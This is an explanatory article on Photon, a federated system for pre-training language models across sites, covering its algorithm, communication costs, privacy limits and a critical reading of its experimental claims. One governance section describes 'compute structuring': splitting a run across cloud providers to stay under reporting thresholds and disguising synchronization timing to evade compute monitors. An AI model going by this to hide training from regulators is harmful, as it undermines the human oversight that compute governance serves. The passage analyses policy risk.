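# Photon and Flower Labs' research on federated pre-training of large language models

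## Why train one language model at many sites, and how the project began

Photon is a software system for pre-training large language models at several sites that keep their own data and exchange model updates over the internet. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text from a large corpus. Developers normally do it inside a data center. Lorenzo Sani, Alex Iacob, Nicholas Lane and colleagues built Photon at CaMLSys, a machine-learning systems lab at the University of Cambridge, and at Flower Labs, a company Lane co-founded that develops the open-source software Flower. *Photon* (Sani, Iacob et al., 2024), presented at the MLSys conference in May 2025, reports models of up to 7 billion parameters that predict text better than conventionally trained ones and took 64 to 512 times less communication and about a third less elapsed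 time to train.

### Why training normally stays in one place

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. In one training step, the model predicts each next word in a batch of text, and the training software computes a gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. An optimizer then shifts every parameter in the direction that lowers the error. To process more text, engineers put a copy of the model on each of many processors (usually GPUs), give each copy a different part of the batch, and average the gradients, so that all copies receive the same update and stay identical. This is standard data-parallel training, the baseline called "centralized" in the Photon papers.

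Workers average their gradients after every step, and a gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For 7 billion parameters at 32 bits each, that is 28 gigabytes. Sending it takes about half a second to a little over two seconds inside a data center, where links typically run at 100 to 400 gigabits per second. At 2.5 gigabits per second, the average bandwidth that Sani and colleagues ask of Photon's participants, it takes 90 seconds, so sending alone would take more than ten days over a run of 10,000 steps. One slow link is enough to cause this delay, because Ring-AllReduce, the usual averaging method, passes data around a ring of workers at the speed of the slowest connection. Jaime Sevilla calculates in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek v3 this way over home internet connections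 would take 5,000 years.

### Local steps and occasional averaging

The step-by-step procedure just described is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In local SGD, workers communicate less often because each takes many steps on its own copy of the model before they average the parameters themselves. If |θ| is the size of the model, T the total number of steps and T_local the number of local steps between synchronizations, traffic falls from on the order of |θ| × T to |θ| × T / T_local. With 500 local steps, the ten days in the example above become about half an hour.

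Federated averaging, which Google researchers introduced for training on phones, does the same arithmetic in a different setting. The workers are now clients, each with its own processors and data, and the data stay where they are. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, a survey of the field, define federated learning by these boundaries between owners. Training goes in rounds:

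1. A server, the aggregator, sends the current model θ to the clients.
2. Client k trains it for the agreed number of local steps and returns its own version, θ_k.
3. The aggregator computes each difference Δ_k = θ − θ_k, averages the differences, and updates the shared model.

The difference Δ_k is called a pseudo-gradient because the aggregator's own optimizer treats it as a gradient. In the simplest case, the aggregator subtracts the full average of these differences from θ, so the new model is the mean of the clients' models.

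With a single local step of plain SGD, this would give exactly the result of standard training. The results diverge from the second step on, because client k then computes its gradient at parameters updated only with its own data. The Photon paper describes the client as working from stale parameters until the next synchronization. During that time the clients' copies of the model drift apart, and Luo and colleagues note that they drift further when clients hold different kinds of text. Communicating less often may therefore make the model learn less well, and the central question of this research is by how much.

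The usual measure of that drop in quality is perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts text it has not trained on, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in late 2023, is the best-known application of the idea to language models, and the Cambridge group compares its own method with it. Each DiLoCo worker runs AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, for up to 500 local steps. An outer optimizer then applies the averaged difference with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the direction of earlier rounds into the current one. Quality fell only slightly at 500 steps, but it falls further as workers are added. Epoch AI infers from later DeepMind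 results that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, and that a naive extrapolation to 10,000 workers implies six times the compute of a centralized run.

### FlowerLLM

The largest model in DeepMind's DiLoCo paper had about 400 million parameters. In March 2024 Lane, Sani and Iacob announced a federated model with 1.3 billion parameters in *Introducing FlowerLLM*. They presented it as beating DeepMind's record by more than a factor of three with the same number of GPUs (16), clients per round and training tokens. Lane (2024) described the set-up that September in a talk at Imperial College London, *The Future of Large Language Models (and AI) is Federated*. The GPUs were at four locations, with client links of only 100 megabits per second. The clients trained on C4, a public corpus of cleaned web pages, divided among them so that every share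 had the same mix. The run therefore tested training over long distances and slow links, but not training on private data or data that differ from site to site.

The record was also only for size. None of the runs in the announcement's comparison used more than 11 billion tokens, while a model this size would need about 26 billion under the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The runs are therefore decent evidence that the procedure works at a billion parameters, but weak evidence of how good a fully trained federated model would be. Lane and colleagues also drew up a checklist on which DeepMind's method met the criteria for distributed training and differing data but not those for mixed hardware and private data. They claimed that FlowerLLM met both of the latter. The claim about private data concerns what the method permits, since the model itself was trained on public web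 text.

*Photon*, a later company post (Sani, Iacob and Lane, 2025), dates the run to March 2023, a year before the announcement. This is probably a slip, because the same post, from May 2025, says the project started "more than a year ago".

The announcement forecast models of at least 30 billion parameters within 2024, but this did not happen. In September, Lane presented a 3-billion-parameter model and listed 7 billion and 30 billion as next steps. The 7-billion-parameter run followed in October, and in May 2025 the group was partway through training a 13-billion-parameter model.

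### What the group wants from it

Access to data has been a central argument for federated training from the start. Developers have trained language models mostly on public text, and the first Photon paper, *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024), cited a projection that demand for high-quality text would exceed the public supply by 2026. Luo and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give 2028. Companies, hospitals and other institutions hold far more text, which they cannot or will not hand over. The FlowerLLM announcement estimates that such data "dwarfs" the conventional kind, though it gives no figure. If a model can be trained where the data is kept, these owners could help build it, whereas today they can at most sell their data to whoever owns the computers. Keeping text on site protects it only partly, because the updates a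 client sends derive from that text and can carry traces of it. Photon gives clients the option of adding masking noise to their updates before sending them.

Processors are the other idle resource. Many organizations own a few good GPUs but have no way to combine them with anyone else's. A slide in Lane's talk went further and presented 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and 20 million phone chips as comparable opportunities. Photon, however, requires every participant to have data-center-grade GPUs with enough memory to train the full model, plus the fast, stable connection mentioned above. This rules out phones, though a university department or a hospital group might qualify.

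Together, the two aims would reduce dependence on large data centers. Sani and colleagues add practical advantages, such as surviving a hardware failure at one site or moving work to wherever electricity is cheap. In the same London talk, Lane predicted that "in the near future" developers would train every state-of-the-art model with federated learning. Two years later, that has not happened. Large companies do spread single runs over several data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, but one company coordinates the whole run, whereas a federation would let independent owners pool private data. In an October 2026 survey of alternatives for the Decentralization Research Center, which is sympathetic to such projects, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen found that frontier-scale training was still concentrated.

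### Why AI governance researchers follow this work

Many proposals for regulating advanced AI start from the fact that training the largest models takes enormous clusters of chips, which governments can find. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, connected this to the Cambridge work within months of the FlowerLLM announcement. In his newsletter, *Import AI 380*, Clark (2024) observed that hundreds of servers working together over long distances are much harder to control than one big data center. He also cautioned that the Cambridge model was small, with fewer parameters than even GPT-2, from 2019.

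By the following spring the models were larger, and the startup Prime Intellect was training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning with 18 contributors on three continents. Clark (2025), writing about INTELLECT-2 in *Import AI 409*, argued that a lot of AI policy assumes only a few companies can amass the necessary compute, and that loose federations of organizations could become a new type of developer. Clark also predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and that month Epoch AI reported that a 72-billion-parameter run was under way.

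Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, list Flower Labs among the startups driving the trend. Some regulations apply only above a threshold of training compute. A developer could avoid them by splitting one run into parallel pieces at different cloud providers, each too small to report, a tactic the paper calls compute structuring. Training methods that synchronize infrequently make this much more practical and leave less for a monitor to notice. The machines training INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's earlier model, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes, and a developer could shift the timing of even those exchanges to disguise the pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up this argument and concludes that within a decade, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically if distributed training keeps scaling.

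Kryś and colleagues also worry that nobody could shut down a run on a network with no central coordinator. This applies only weakly to Photon, where an aggregator selects the clients and directs every round, so anyone with access to the aggregator can stop the run.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin F. Pilz call these fears overstated. They argue that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites, so a government can track chip purchases and ask cloud providers to share records of their largest customers. Sevilla's estimates support this view. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models. The compute used in such runs was growing by a factor of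 20 a year, against 5 for frontier models, and would take five and a half years to catch up at those rates. Sevilla doubts that volunteers and small firms can gather that many chips this decade.

The doubters have the stronger argument about frontier models, and Kryś and colleagues largely agree. Infrequent synchronization removes the need for fast links between sites but does not reduce the number of chips needed. The project started far below the frontier. Training FlowerLLM took fewer than 10^20 operations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, while the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Compute structuring is harder to dismiss, because the developer in that scenario can pay for the chips and wants only to hide the total amount of computation. Heim and Pilz's answer depends on cloud providers sharing information, and Kryś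 and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly.

Reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, needs fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training does. Transformer reports that a shift of effort toward it could remove some of the large, visible facilities on which monitoring relies. According to Epoch AI, even networks that never reach the frontier would matter to a regulator, because rules that governments enforce through large data centers cannot bind models small enough to train without one.

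## How Photon runs a training round

Sani and colleagues built Photon on top of Flower in about 16,000 lines of code. They describe a full training run in 28 lines of pseudocode, Algorithm 1 of the Photon paper. The run uses an aggregator, a client at each site, data sources that feed the clients, and a communication module named Link.

### The components

The aggregator needs disk space for checkpoints (saved copies of the model), but it can run on an ordinary processor without a GPU, as Sani and colleagues noted in their May 2024 paper. Either a participating institution or a third party that all the institutions trust can operate it.

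A client trains the model on its site's GPUs and can join or leave at any point in the run. Storage servers called data sources stream text samples to the client as fast as training uses them. Because the data source and client are separate programs, a publisher with a large archive and no GPUs can work with a laboratory that has GPUs but no large archive. The archive then leaves the publisher's premises under a private agreement between the two, but no other participant receives it.

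Link carries the model, training instructions and metrics between the aggregator and the clients. It encrypts this traffic with TLS, the protocol that protects websites, and by default uses only lossless compression on the model.

### From the shared model to the next one

At the start of a run, the aggregator initializes the model or takes an existing one from a client. In each round t, it then picks K clients at random from the federation and sends them the current parameters θ_t. (In the billion-parameter runs, it used every client in every round: eight for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and four for the larger two.) The clients work in parallel, and each one

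1. connects to its data sources and merges them into a single stream of text;
2. checks what hardware it has, then chooses a batch size and a way to divide the work among its GPUs;
3. trains for the agreed number of local steps, 500 in the billion-parameter runs and between 64 and 512 in the main experiments with a 125-million-parameter model;
4. saves a checkpoint of the model and of its position in the data, so that it can resume after a crash;
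5. applies any post-processing, such as compression or added noise, and returns its model θ_k.

The aggregator computes the pseudo-gradients and averages them:

Δ_k = θ_t − θ_k

Δ = (1/K) Σ_k Δ_k

Algorithm 1 leaves open which server optimizer then applies Δ. A standard one has a server learning rate η and a momentum μ, which determines how much of the earlier rounds' direction m carries over:

m_t = μ m_(t−1) + Δ

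θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η m_t

Apart from the comparisons with DiLoCo, the Photon experiments use η = 1 and μ = 0 by default. The old parameters then cancel out:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − (1/K) Σ_k (θ_t − θ_k) = (1/K) Σ_k θ_k

Suppose a parameter is 1.0 and two clients return 0.8 and 0.9. The differences are 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.15, so a server learning rate of 1 gives a new value of 0.85, halfway between the clients' values. A server learning rate of 0.5 would move the parameter half as far, to 0.925. The average is unweighted, so a client with little data counts as much as one with a huge amount.

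Before adopting plain averaging, the group used server momentum in its early 1.3-billion-parameter run. According to slides from Lane's London talk, the aggregated model could "blow up", so the group tracked the model's norm (its overall size) after each aggregation and adjusted the server learning rate when necessary. Averaging is safer in this respect because the result's norm cannot exceed the largest norm among the clients' models, whereas momentum can carry the parameters beyond anything the clients returned.

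### Sites with slow internal connections

Most of Photon's flexibility is in step 2 of the list above, which adapts to each client's hardware. If the model and a reasonable batch fit on one GPU, a single GPU can serve as a client. On a server with several GPUs, the client uses standard data-parallel training if each GPU can hold a full copy of the model. Otherwise it uses fully sharded data parallelism, which splits the parameters among the GPUs and fetches each part when it is needed. This reduces memory use per GPU in proportion to the number of GPUs, but requires about 1.5 times as much communication as standard data parallelism.

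If a site has several servers, the client checks whether they are connected by RDMA, a fast data-center networking technology that lets one machine read and write another's memory directly. If they are, the client trains on all the servers as one cluster. If not, it sets up a small federation of its own. It divides its text among the servers (at random, unless the user specifies otherwise), trains a separate copy of θ_t on each, averages the results and returns one model.

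In Algorithm 1, the poorly connected servers at a site average their models only once, at the end of the round, and the aggregator treats the result like a model from any other client. The arithmetic is the same as if each server had joined as a separate client, except that four such servers at one university are weighted together as one client. This saves internet traffic, since the university uploads one model instead of four.

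*Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026), which proposes using federation to organize training inside a supercomputer, states that neither DiLoCo nor Photon envisages this within a single cluster. That is not quite right for Photon, given the branch just described. But Sani and colleagues report no experiment that isolates that branch, and they did not study the traffic it would cause in a large cluster, which is the subject of the newer paper.

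### Three ways to combine the updates

Sani and colleagues implement three ways to combine the clients' models. In the parameter-server method, which Algorithm 1 seems to describe, every client uploads its model to the aggregator. In the other two, the clients exchange data directly. With AllReduce, each client sends its model to every other client and computes the average itself. With Ring-AllReduce, each client splits its model into as many pieces as there are clients, and the clients pass the pieces around a ring, first to add up their values and then to distribute the totals.

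For a model of size M and N clients, the parameter server receives N × M of data per round and sends the same amount back. With AllReduce, each client sends (N − 1) × M, so total traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. Sani and colleagues give N²M as the figure per worker, but it is the approximate total for all workers. With Ring-AllReduce, each client sends 2M(N − 1)/N, which stays below 2M however many clients take part. The table gives these amounts for four clients and a 7-billion-parameter model, which is 28 gigabytes in size.

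| Method | Sent by each client | Total traffic | If a client drops out | Who receives a client's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter server | 28 GB | 224 GB, including the new model sent back | The others' updates still count | The aggregator only |
| AllReduce | 84 GB | 336 GB | The others' updates still count | Every other client |
| Ring-AllReduce | 42 GB | 168 GB | The exchange fails | Neighbors in the ring, mostly as partial sums |

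The ring has the lowest total, but it runs at the speed of its slowest link. In the group's network, with sites in England, Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra, that was the 0.8-gigabit-per-second connection between Quebec and Maharashtra. With the aggregator in England as parameter server, the slowest link ran at 1.5 gigabits per second. At those speeds, the ring would take about seven minutes to combine the 7-billion-parameter model. The parameter server would take about five, if all its links to the clients could run at full speed at once. Both times are short compared with the local training in a round, which took more than four hours for this model. The ring becomes attractive when there are enough clients to overload a single server.

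A ring also conflicts with two of the reasons for federating. It needs every member to stay connected during the exchange, whereas Photon's clients are supposed to be free to come and go. If privacy rules forbid participants from sending one another updates, the parameter server is the only method left.

### What protects the data

Photon does not move data, but its updates can carry traces of the text behind them. Sani and colleagues are therefore too quick, in the first version of the Photon paper, to describe the system as compliant with privacy constraints because the data stays in place. The aggregator holds both θ_t and θ_k, so whoever runs it can work out exactly how one hospital's records changed the model. The finished model may also have memorized passages, which anyone with access to it could try to extract. Photon always applies encryption, which protects against eavesdroppers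 on the network but not against either of these risks.

Secure aggregation is one of two optional protections that go further. Clients mask their updates with random values that cancel out in the sum, so the aggregator can recover only the total. This works poorly in very small federations. With two clients and plain averaging, either client can recover the other's model by doubling the new model and subtracting its own. Secure aggregation also does not stop the finished model from revealing what it has memorized.

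Differential privacy also addresses memorization. Clients limit the size of their updates and add random noise, so that the result depends only slightly on any one contribution. The small number of participants is again a difficulty, because averaging over K clients reduces independent noise by a factor of √K, which is 100 for ten thousand phones but only 2 for Photon's four sites. The same protection would therefore reduce model quality much more at Photon's scale. Sani and colleagues trained their models on public text and do not report how strong a guarantee Photon could give or how much quality it would lose.

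In the May 2024 paper, Sani and colleagues also argued that federated learning makes memorization less likely because it brings in data that models have not seen. This argument has some merit, since models memorize repeated text most easily. But the group did not measure this effect, and the new data would be the private text that needs protecting.

### Small batches and a high learning rate

The learning rate determines how far the optimizer moves the parameters in each training step. Developers like large batches because averaging over many sequences gives a steadier gradient, which allows larger steps. Photon combines large steps with small batches. Each client uses whatever batch size its GPUs can process efficiently but keeps the maximum learning rate of the centralized recipe.

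It also lowers the learning rate more slowly. In both kinds of training, after a short warm-up, the learning rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its maximum. If the centralized recipe takes T steps for this with batch size B, a Photon client with batch size B_small takes

T × B / B_small

steps. For the 125-million-parameter model, the centralized batch is 256 sequences and the schedule lasts 5,120 steps. A Photon client has one H100 GPU and a batch of 32, so its schedule lasts 5,120 × 256/32 = 40,960 steps.

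Each schedule covers about 2.7 billion tokens, close to the 2.5 billion recommended for a model this size. But the Photon schedule counts only one client's steps, while all the clients train at the same time. With four clients, Sani and colleagues reached 2.3 billion tokens after 9,000 steps per client, only 22 percent of the way through the schedule. By the cosine formula, the learning rate was then still about 90 percent of its maximum. In a centralized run, it would have fallen to about 14 percent after the same amount of text. A client that follows this recipe therefore trains at nearly the full learning rate for practically the whole run.

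When Sani and colleagues tried small batches in centralized training, it always diverged unless they cut the maximum learning rate in proportion to the batch size, to an eighth for a batch of 32. They attribute Photon's stability to averaging the clients' updates, which preserves what the updates have in common and cancels much of their individual noise. If K updates were equally long and perpendicular to one another, their average would be 1/√K as long, or half the length for four clients. Earlier research had found that client updates are close to perpendicular. The group also suggests that the remaining noise leads training toward "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the error and which tend to do better on new text. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments do not separate it from other possible causes.

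All the evidence for the recipe comes from the 125-million-parameter model. In the billion-parameter runs, each client used the same batch size as the centralized baseline, which was 512 sequences for the 1.3- and 3-billion-parameter models and 1,024 for the 7-billion one. Because the batches were equal, the schedules did not need to be stretched and also matched the baselines, at 24,800, 51,500 and 63,900 steps. Small batches therefore cannot explain why the larger Photon models reached lower perplexity than their baselines. A simpler possible explanation is that four clients with full-sized batches process four times as much text per step.

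### Starting each round with a fresh optimizer

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. In the billion-parameter runs, Photon's clients discarded both averages at the end of each round and restarted them from zero, but the learning-rate schedule continued from round to round. A client that has missed several rounds therefore needs only the current model to rejoin.

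The other benefit is less network traffic. Each of the two averages has as many entries as the model has parameters, so sending both along with the parameters would triple the volume, from 28 to 84 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model. Clients could avoid that by storing their averages locally, but aggregation replaces the model those averages were computed on.

Resetting the optimizer probably does little harm when a round has 500 local steps. At the group's settings, AdamW's running averages mostly reflect the last 10 and the last 20 steps, so they refill early in the round. The first few steps are cruder, however. Immediately after a reset, AdamW moves almost every parameter by the full learning rate in the direction indicated by a single batch, even if the evidence for that direction is weak. For the later 13-billion-parameter model, Sani and colleagues gave up the saving and synchronized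 the optimizer states.

### What a site needs to take part

Photon splits a model among the GPUs at one site but never across sites, so every site needs enough memory to train the whole model. By the usual estimate of 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of the computation. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, and each of the four sites in the 7-billion-parameter run had eight H100s. Adding sites brings more text and processing power, but the site with the least memory still limits the size of the model.

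A client also needs an already tokenized corpus, but its GPUs do not have to be available for the whole run. Its network connection can be slower than the stated requirements. Sani and colleagues assume a stable connection averaging 2.5 gigabits per second and describe Link as designed for at least 1, but one connection in their network ran at 0.8, and the company advertised links below 1 gigabit per second as sufficient in a May 2025 post. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the 7-billion-parameter model takes under four minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the speed in the FlowerLLM run, it would take 37 minutes, which is slow but tolerable when local training between transfers lasts more than four hours.

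### Whether the code is available

In March 2024 Lane and colleagues promised to release FlowerLLM's source code, model weights and training settings. The first version of the Photon paper, that November, called the system open source and linked to a complete implementation, but in an anonymized repository of the kind authors set up for peer reviewers. An appendix to the published paper describes a package under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, with scripts that train the 125-million-parameter model both ways on a small sample of C4. The package can run on one GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory. An outsider could use it to check the basic mechanism, but it has no ready-made scripts for the billion-parameter experiments.

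Outsiders probably cannot get Photon's code. Sani and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that they had made it available, but on the lead author's page about the paper they only promise to release it soon, in a notice that may be out of date. The paper's appendix refers readers to Flower Labs' research page, *Leading Decentralized LLM Research*, which lists the paper but has no link to the code. The appendix also mentions an archived copy on the repository Zenodo, without giving its identifier. Flower Labs does offer a different program for federated pre-training, *SPRIN-D*, which wraps the training loop of nanoGPT, a small open-source project, in Flower. It could be used to experiment with the general method, but it is not Photon and would not reproduce the paper's results.

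## What the Photon experiments measured

Sani and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 3 and 7 billion parameters using Photon and, for comparison, using standard data-parallel training. They measured perplexity on held-out text from C4, and Photon's models had lower perplexity at all three sizes.

| Model | Photon clients | Photon perplexity | Centralized perplexity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
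| 1.3 billion | 8, with 2 or 4 H100s each | 20.1 | 23.2 | 13.4% |
| 3 billion | 4, with 4 H100s each | 15.7 | 18.2 | 13.7% |
| 7 billion | 4, with 8 H100s each | 13.8 | 16.6 | 16.9% |

The 1.3-billion-parameter run used all five sites in the group's network, and the two larger runs used the four outside England. Sani and colleagues shuffled C4 and cut it into 64 equal shards, so every client had the same mix of text.

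### Equal steps, unequal amounts of text

Each client in the 7-billion-parameter run used a batch as large as the baseline's, so the four clients together processed 8.4 million tokens per step, compared with 2.1 million for the baseline. The October 2024 revision of the group's first Photon paper reports that each client processed 22 billion tokens in total, and the federation 88 billion. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had eight clients, it reports 7 billion tokens per client and 59 billion for the federation.

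Sani and colleagues say Photon achieved its lower perplexities with the same computational resources as the baselines. But their timing figures, worked through below, suggest that Photon needed about 92 billion tokens to reach the perplexity that the 7-billion-parameter baseline reached with about 46 billion, half as many. The reported perplexities of 13.8 for Photon and 16.6 for the baseline were therefore probably measured after equal numbers of steps, when Photon had read four times as many tokens.

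The runs also stopped early. Photon's 7-billion-parameter run ended after about 10,500 of its 63,900 scheduled steps, when the learning rate was still 94 percent of its maximum. Models usually improve a good deal as the learning rate falls, because smaller steps leave less noise in the parameters. Averaging four clients' models also removes some of that noise, so stopping early probably made Photon look better by comparison. Full-length runs might have shown a smaller gap.

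Google researchers have since compared DiLoCo with standard training on equal amounts of text. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters with each method, using 20 tokens per parameter. They divided one batch among the DiLoCo workers instead of giving each worker a full one. With four workers, the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) was 2.0 percent higher than in standard training at 35 million parameters and 0.3 percent higher at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion. At 10 billion, that amounts to 0.6 percent higher perplexity. With two workers, the loss was slightly lower than in standard training from 2.4 billion parameters up. With eight, it was 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion, the largest size tested with eight workers.

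DiLoCo differs from Photon, and its workers synchronized every 30 steps in these experiments rather than every 500. But the methods are very similar, and DiLoCo came within one percent of standard training when both used the same text, so most of Photon's 13 to 17 percent advantage very likely comes from training on more text. A centralized run with a batch four times as large would be the obvious control. The DiLoCo results are still encouraging for federated training because they indicate that infrequent synchronization barely reduces quality for large models trained across few sites.

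The group's papers give different accounts of how it trained the models. The October 2024 revision and the Photon paper report identical benchmark scores, so they presumably describe the same models. The revision lists a server learning rate of 0.7 with momentum 0.9 and, for the two larger models, a pool of 64 clients with four taking part in each round. The Photon paper lists plain averaging and a pool of four. The revision also describes the 1.3-billion-parameter model as nearly identical to its baseline, while the Photon paper reports it as 13.4 percent ahead.

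### Where the 35 percent comes from

Sani and colleagues report that training the 7-billion-parameter model took 95.6 hours with Photon, 35 percent less than the 147.9 hours with the baseline. Photon spent 95.5 hours computing and 0.1 communicating, while the baseline spent 50.7 hours computing and 97.2 communicating.

These totals come from a formula, not a clock. In simplified form it is

T = s/ν + r × V/B

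where s is the number of training steps, ν the number of steps per second, r the number of synchronizations, V the data each site sends per synchronization and B the bandwidth of the slowest link. The group measured the computing speeds and assumed that B was 10 gigabits per second. In its real network the slowest link in the ring ran at 0.8.

The following calculations use the paper's figures but do not appear in it. The reported hours correspond to a V of about 20 gigabytes, the amount each of four sites in a ring would send for a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter. Sending this much at 10 gigabits per second takes 16 seconds.

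- The baseline takes 21,900 steps at 0.12 per second, which is 50.7 hours. It synchronizes after every step, and 21,900 exchanges of 16 seconds add 97 hours.
- Photon takes 11,000 steps at 0.032 per second, which is 95.5 hours. It synchronizes 22 times, which adds six minutes.

A Photon step takes almost four times as long as a baseline step because each of the four sites processes a whole batch, whereas in the baseline they split one batch between them. Photon needs half as many steps, but each covers four times the text, so it does about twice the computing to avoid nearly all the communication. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the network.

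| Slowest link | Baseline | Photon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 gigabits per second | 1,266 hours | 97 hours |
| 2.5 | 440 hours | 96 hours |
| 10 (the paper's assumption) | 148 hours | 96 hours |
| 22 | 95 hours | 96 hours |
| 100 | 60 hours | 96 hours |
| 400 | 53 hours | 96 hours |

Photon and the baseline would take equally long at roughly 22 gigabits per second. Data centers have 100 to 400, and at those speeds the baseline would finish in little more than half Photon's time. Over the group's actual links, Photon would be 13 times faster, so the 35 percent figure understates its advantage there. The results for the smaller models follow the same pattern. Photon cut the calculated time from 26.7 to 18.0 hours at 1.3 billion parameters and from 56.6 to 25.2 hours at 3 billion, and the baseline would match it at about 18 and 45 gigabits per second, respectively.

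Two assumptions in the formula matter a lot when Photon and the baseline take nearly the same time. The first is that the baseline's processors sit idle during every exchange. PyTorch, the software the group used, normally starts sending some gradients while it is still computing others. If sending and computing overlapped perfectly, the baseline would take 97 hours at 10 gigabits per second and Photon would have no advantage. Real overlap is partial, so the baseline's true time is between 97 and 148 hours.

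The result also depends on the number of processors. More GPUs per site shorten each step but not the exchange that follows it, so standard training needs a faster network to keep up. Charles and colleagues simulated a 10-billion-parameter model on enough hardware to finish a step in 0.8 seconds. Standard training needed 105 gigabits per second to spend half its time computing, while DiLoCo with 100 local steps needed 1.4. They also calculated that DiLoCo would usually finish first even at 400 gigabits per second, because it tolerates larger batches and can use more chips at once. The tie at 22 gigabits per second is therefore specific to Photon's experiment, with 32 GPUs and full-sized batches at every site, and is not a general limit on training with infrequent synchronization.

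### The communication and throughput claims

Photon communicates 64 to 512 times less than training that synchronizes at every step, because it synchronizes only once every 64 to 512 local steps. No experiment is needed to show this. Over the whole 7-billion-parameter run, the saving was closer to 1,000 times because Photon also took half as many steps. The saving per step is the most solid of the headline claims, but it doesn't determine how many steps a run will need.

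The paper also claims, in its list of contributions, that Photon processes up to 20 percent more samples per second than centralized training, and the company's May 2025 post repeats this. None of the paper's tables shows a 20 percent difference. The nearest evidence is the speeds used in the formula. Four Photon clients at 0.032 steps per second process 131 sequences per second, 7 percent more than the baseline's 123 when its communication time is excluded. Including communication at 10 gigabits per second lowers the baseline's rate to 42, which makes Photon about three times as fast. The 20 percent figure may come from another model size or an unpublished measurement.

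### The comparison with DiLoCo

Sani and colleagues compared Photon with DiLoCo only on the 125-million-parameter model. Both methods used a batch of 32 sequences per client, and the group calculated the time until the model reached a perplexity of 42, close to the centralized result, and of 35. Photon took about half as long in every case. These are the results for 35:

| Clients | DiLoCo | Photon |
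|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,517 seconds (76 rounds) | 10,015 seconds (39 rounds) |
| 4 | 19,033 seconds (74 rounds) | 9,516 seconds (37 rounds) |
| 8 | 20,335 seconds (79 rounds) | 9,524 seconds (37 rounds) |

The round counts are inferred: at the two steps per second that the group assumes, the times match whole numbers of 512-step rounds exactly.

DiLoCo's server learning rate was 0.1 in this comparison, so its first round moves the shared model less than a fifth of the way to the clients' average, while Photon's moves it all the way. DiLoCo's momentum compensates for the smaller step, but only after about ten rounds. Charles and colleagues found that the best server learning rate rises with the number of workers and the number of local steps, and the lowest value in their main search was 0.2. So 0.1 looks low for eight clients and 512 local steps. It may still have been the best choice here,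 because Photon's small batches and high client learning rate are unusual conditions for DiLoCo, and a larger server step could have been unstable.

The October 2024 revision contains some further evidence for plain averaging. Sani and colleagues report that server momentum sped up early training, but that the model's parameters then grew and training eventually diverged. They saw the same when clients kept their optimizer states between rounds. Photon beat DiLoCo under Photon's recipe at one small size, but nobody has shown that it would beat a DiLoCo run tuned as carefully as Google's, or that the factor of two holds for models with billions of parameters.

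In the table, going from two Photon clients to eight quadrupled the hardware but saved two rounds out of 39, or 5 percent of the time. According to the abstract, training time falls as compute is added, much as in centralized training. The group's other experiments with this model, which used 1 to 16 clients, support this for 64 local steps per round, where more clients clearly shortened training, but the returns diminished with 128 or 512 steps. A federation therefore has to choose, to some extent, between communicating rarely and getting a substantial speed-up from new members.

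### Clients with different data

Sani and colleagues also ran a harder test than randomly divided C4, using parts of The Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Each client received text from one source, either scientific papers from arXiv, web pages from C4, Wikipedia or books from Project Gutenberg. When all 4, 8 or 16 clients took part, training went much as it had with uniform data, although extra clients saved less time because their updates conflicted more. When the aggregator picked only 4 or 8 of the 16 clients per round, perplexity fluctuated more and fell more slowly.

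In an earlier experiment in the October 2024 revision, Sani and colleagues divided The Pile into eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers and programming questions, and trained models of 75 and 125 million parameters on them. Perplexity was very high in the first rounds, then fell to a level comparable with the centralized baseline. These results make it credible that federated training can cope with differences in genre. They provide little evidence about a federation whose members work in different languages, because the models were small and the text was nearly all English.

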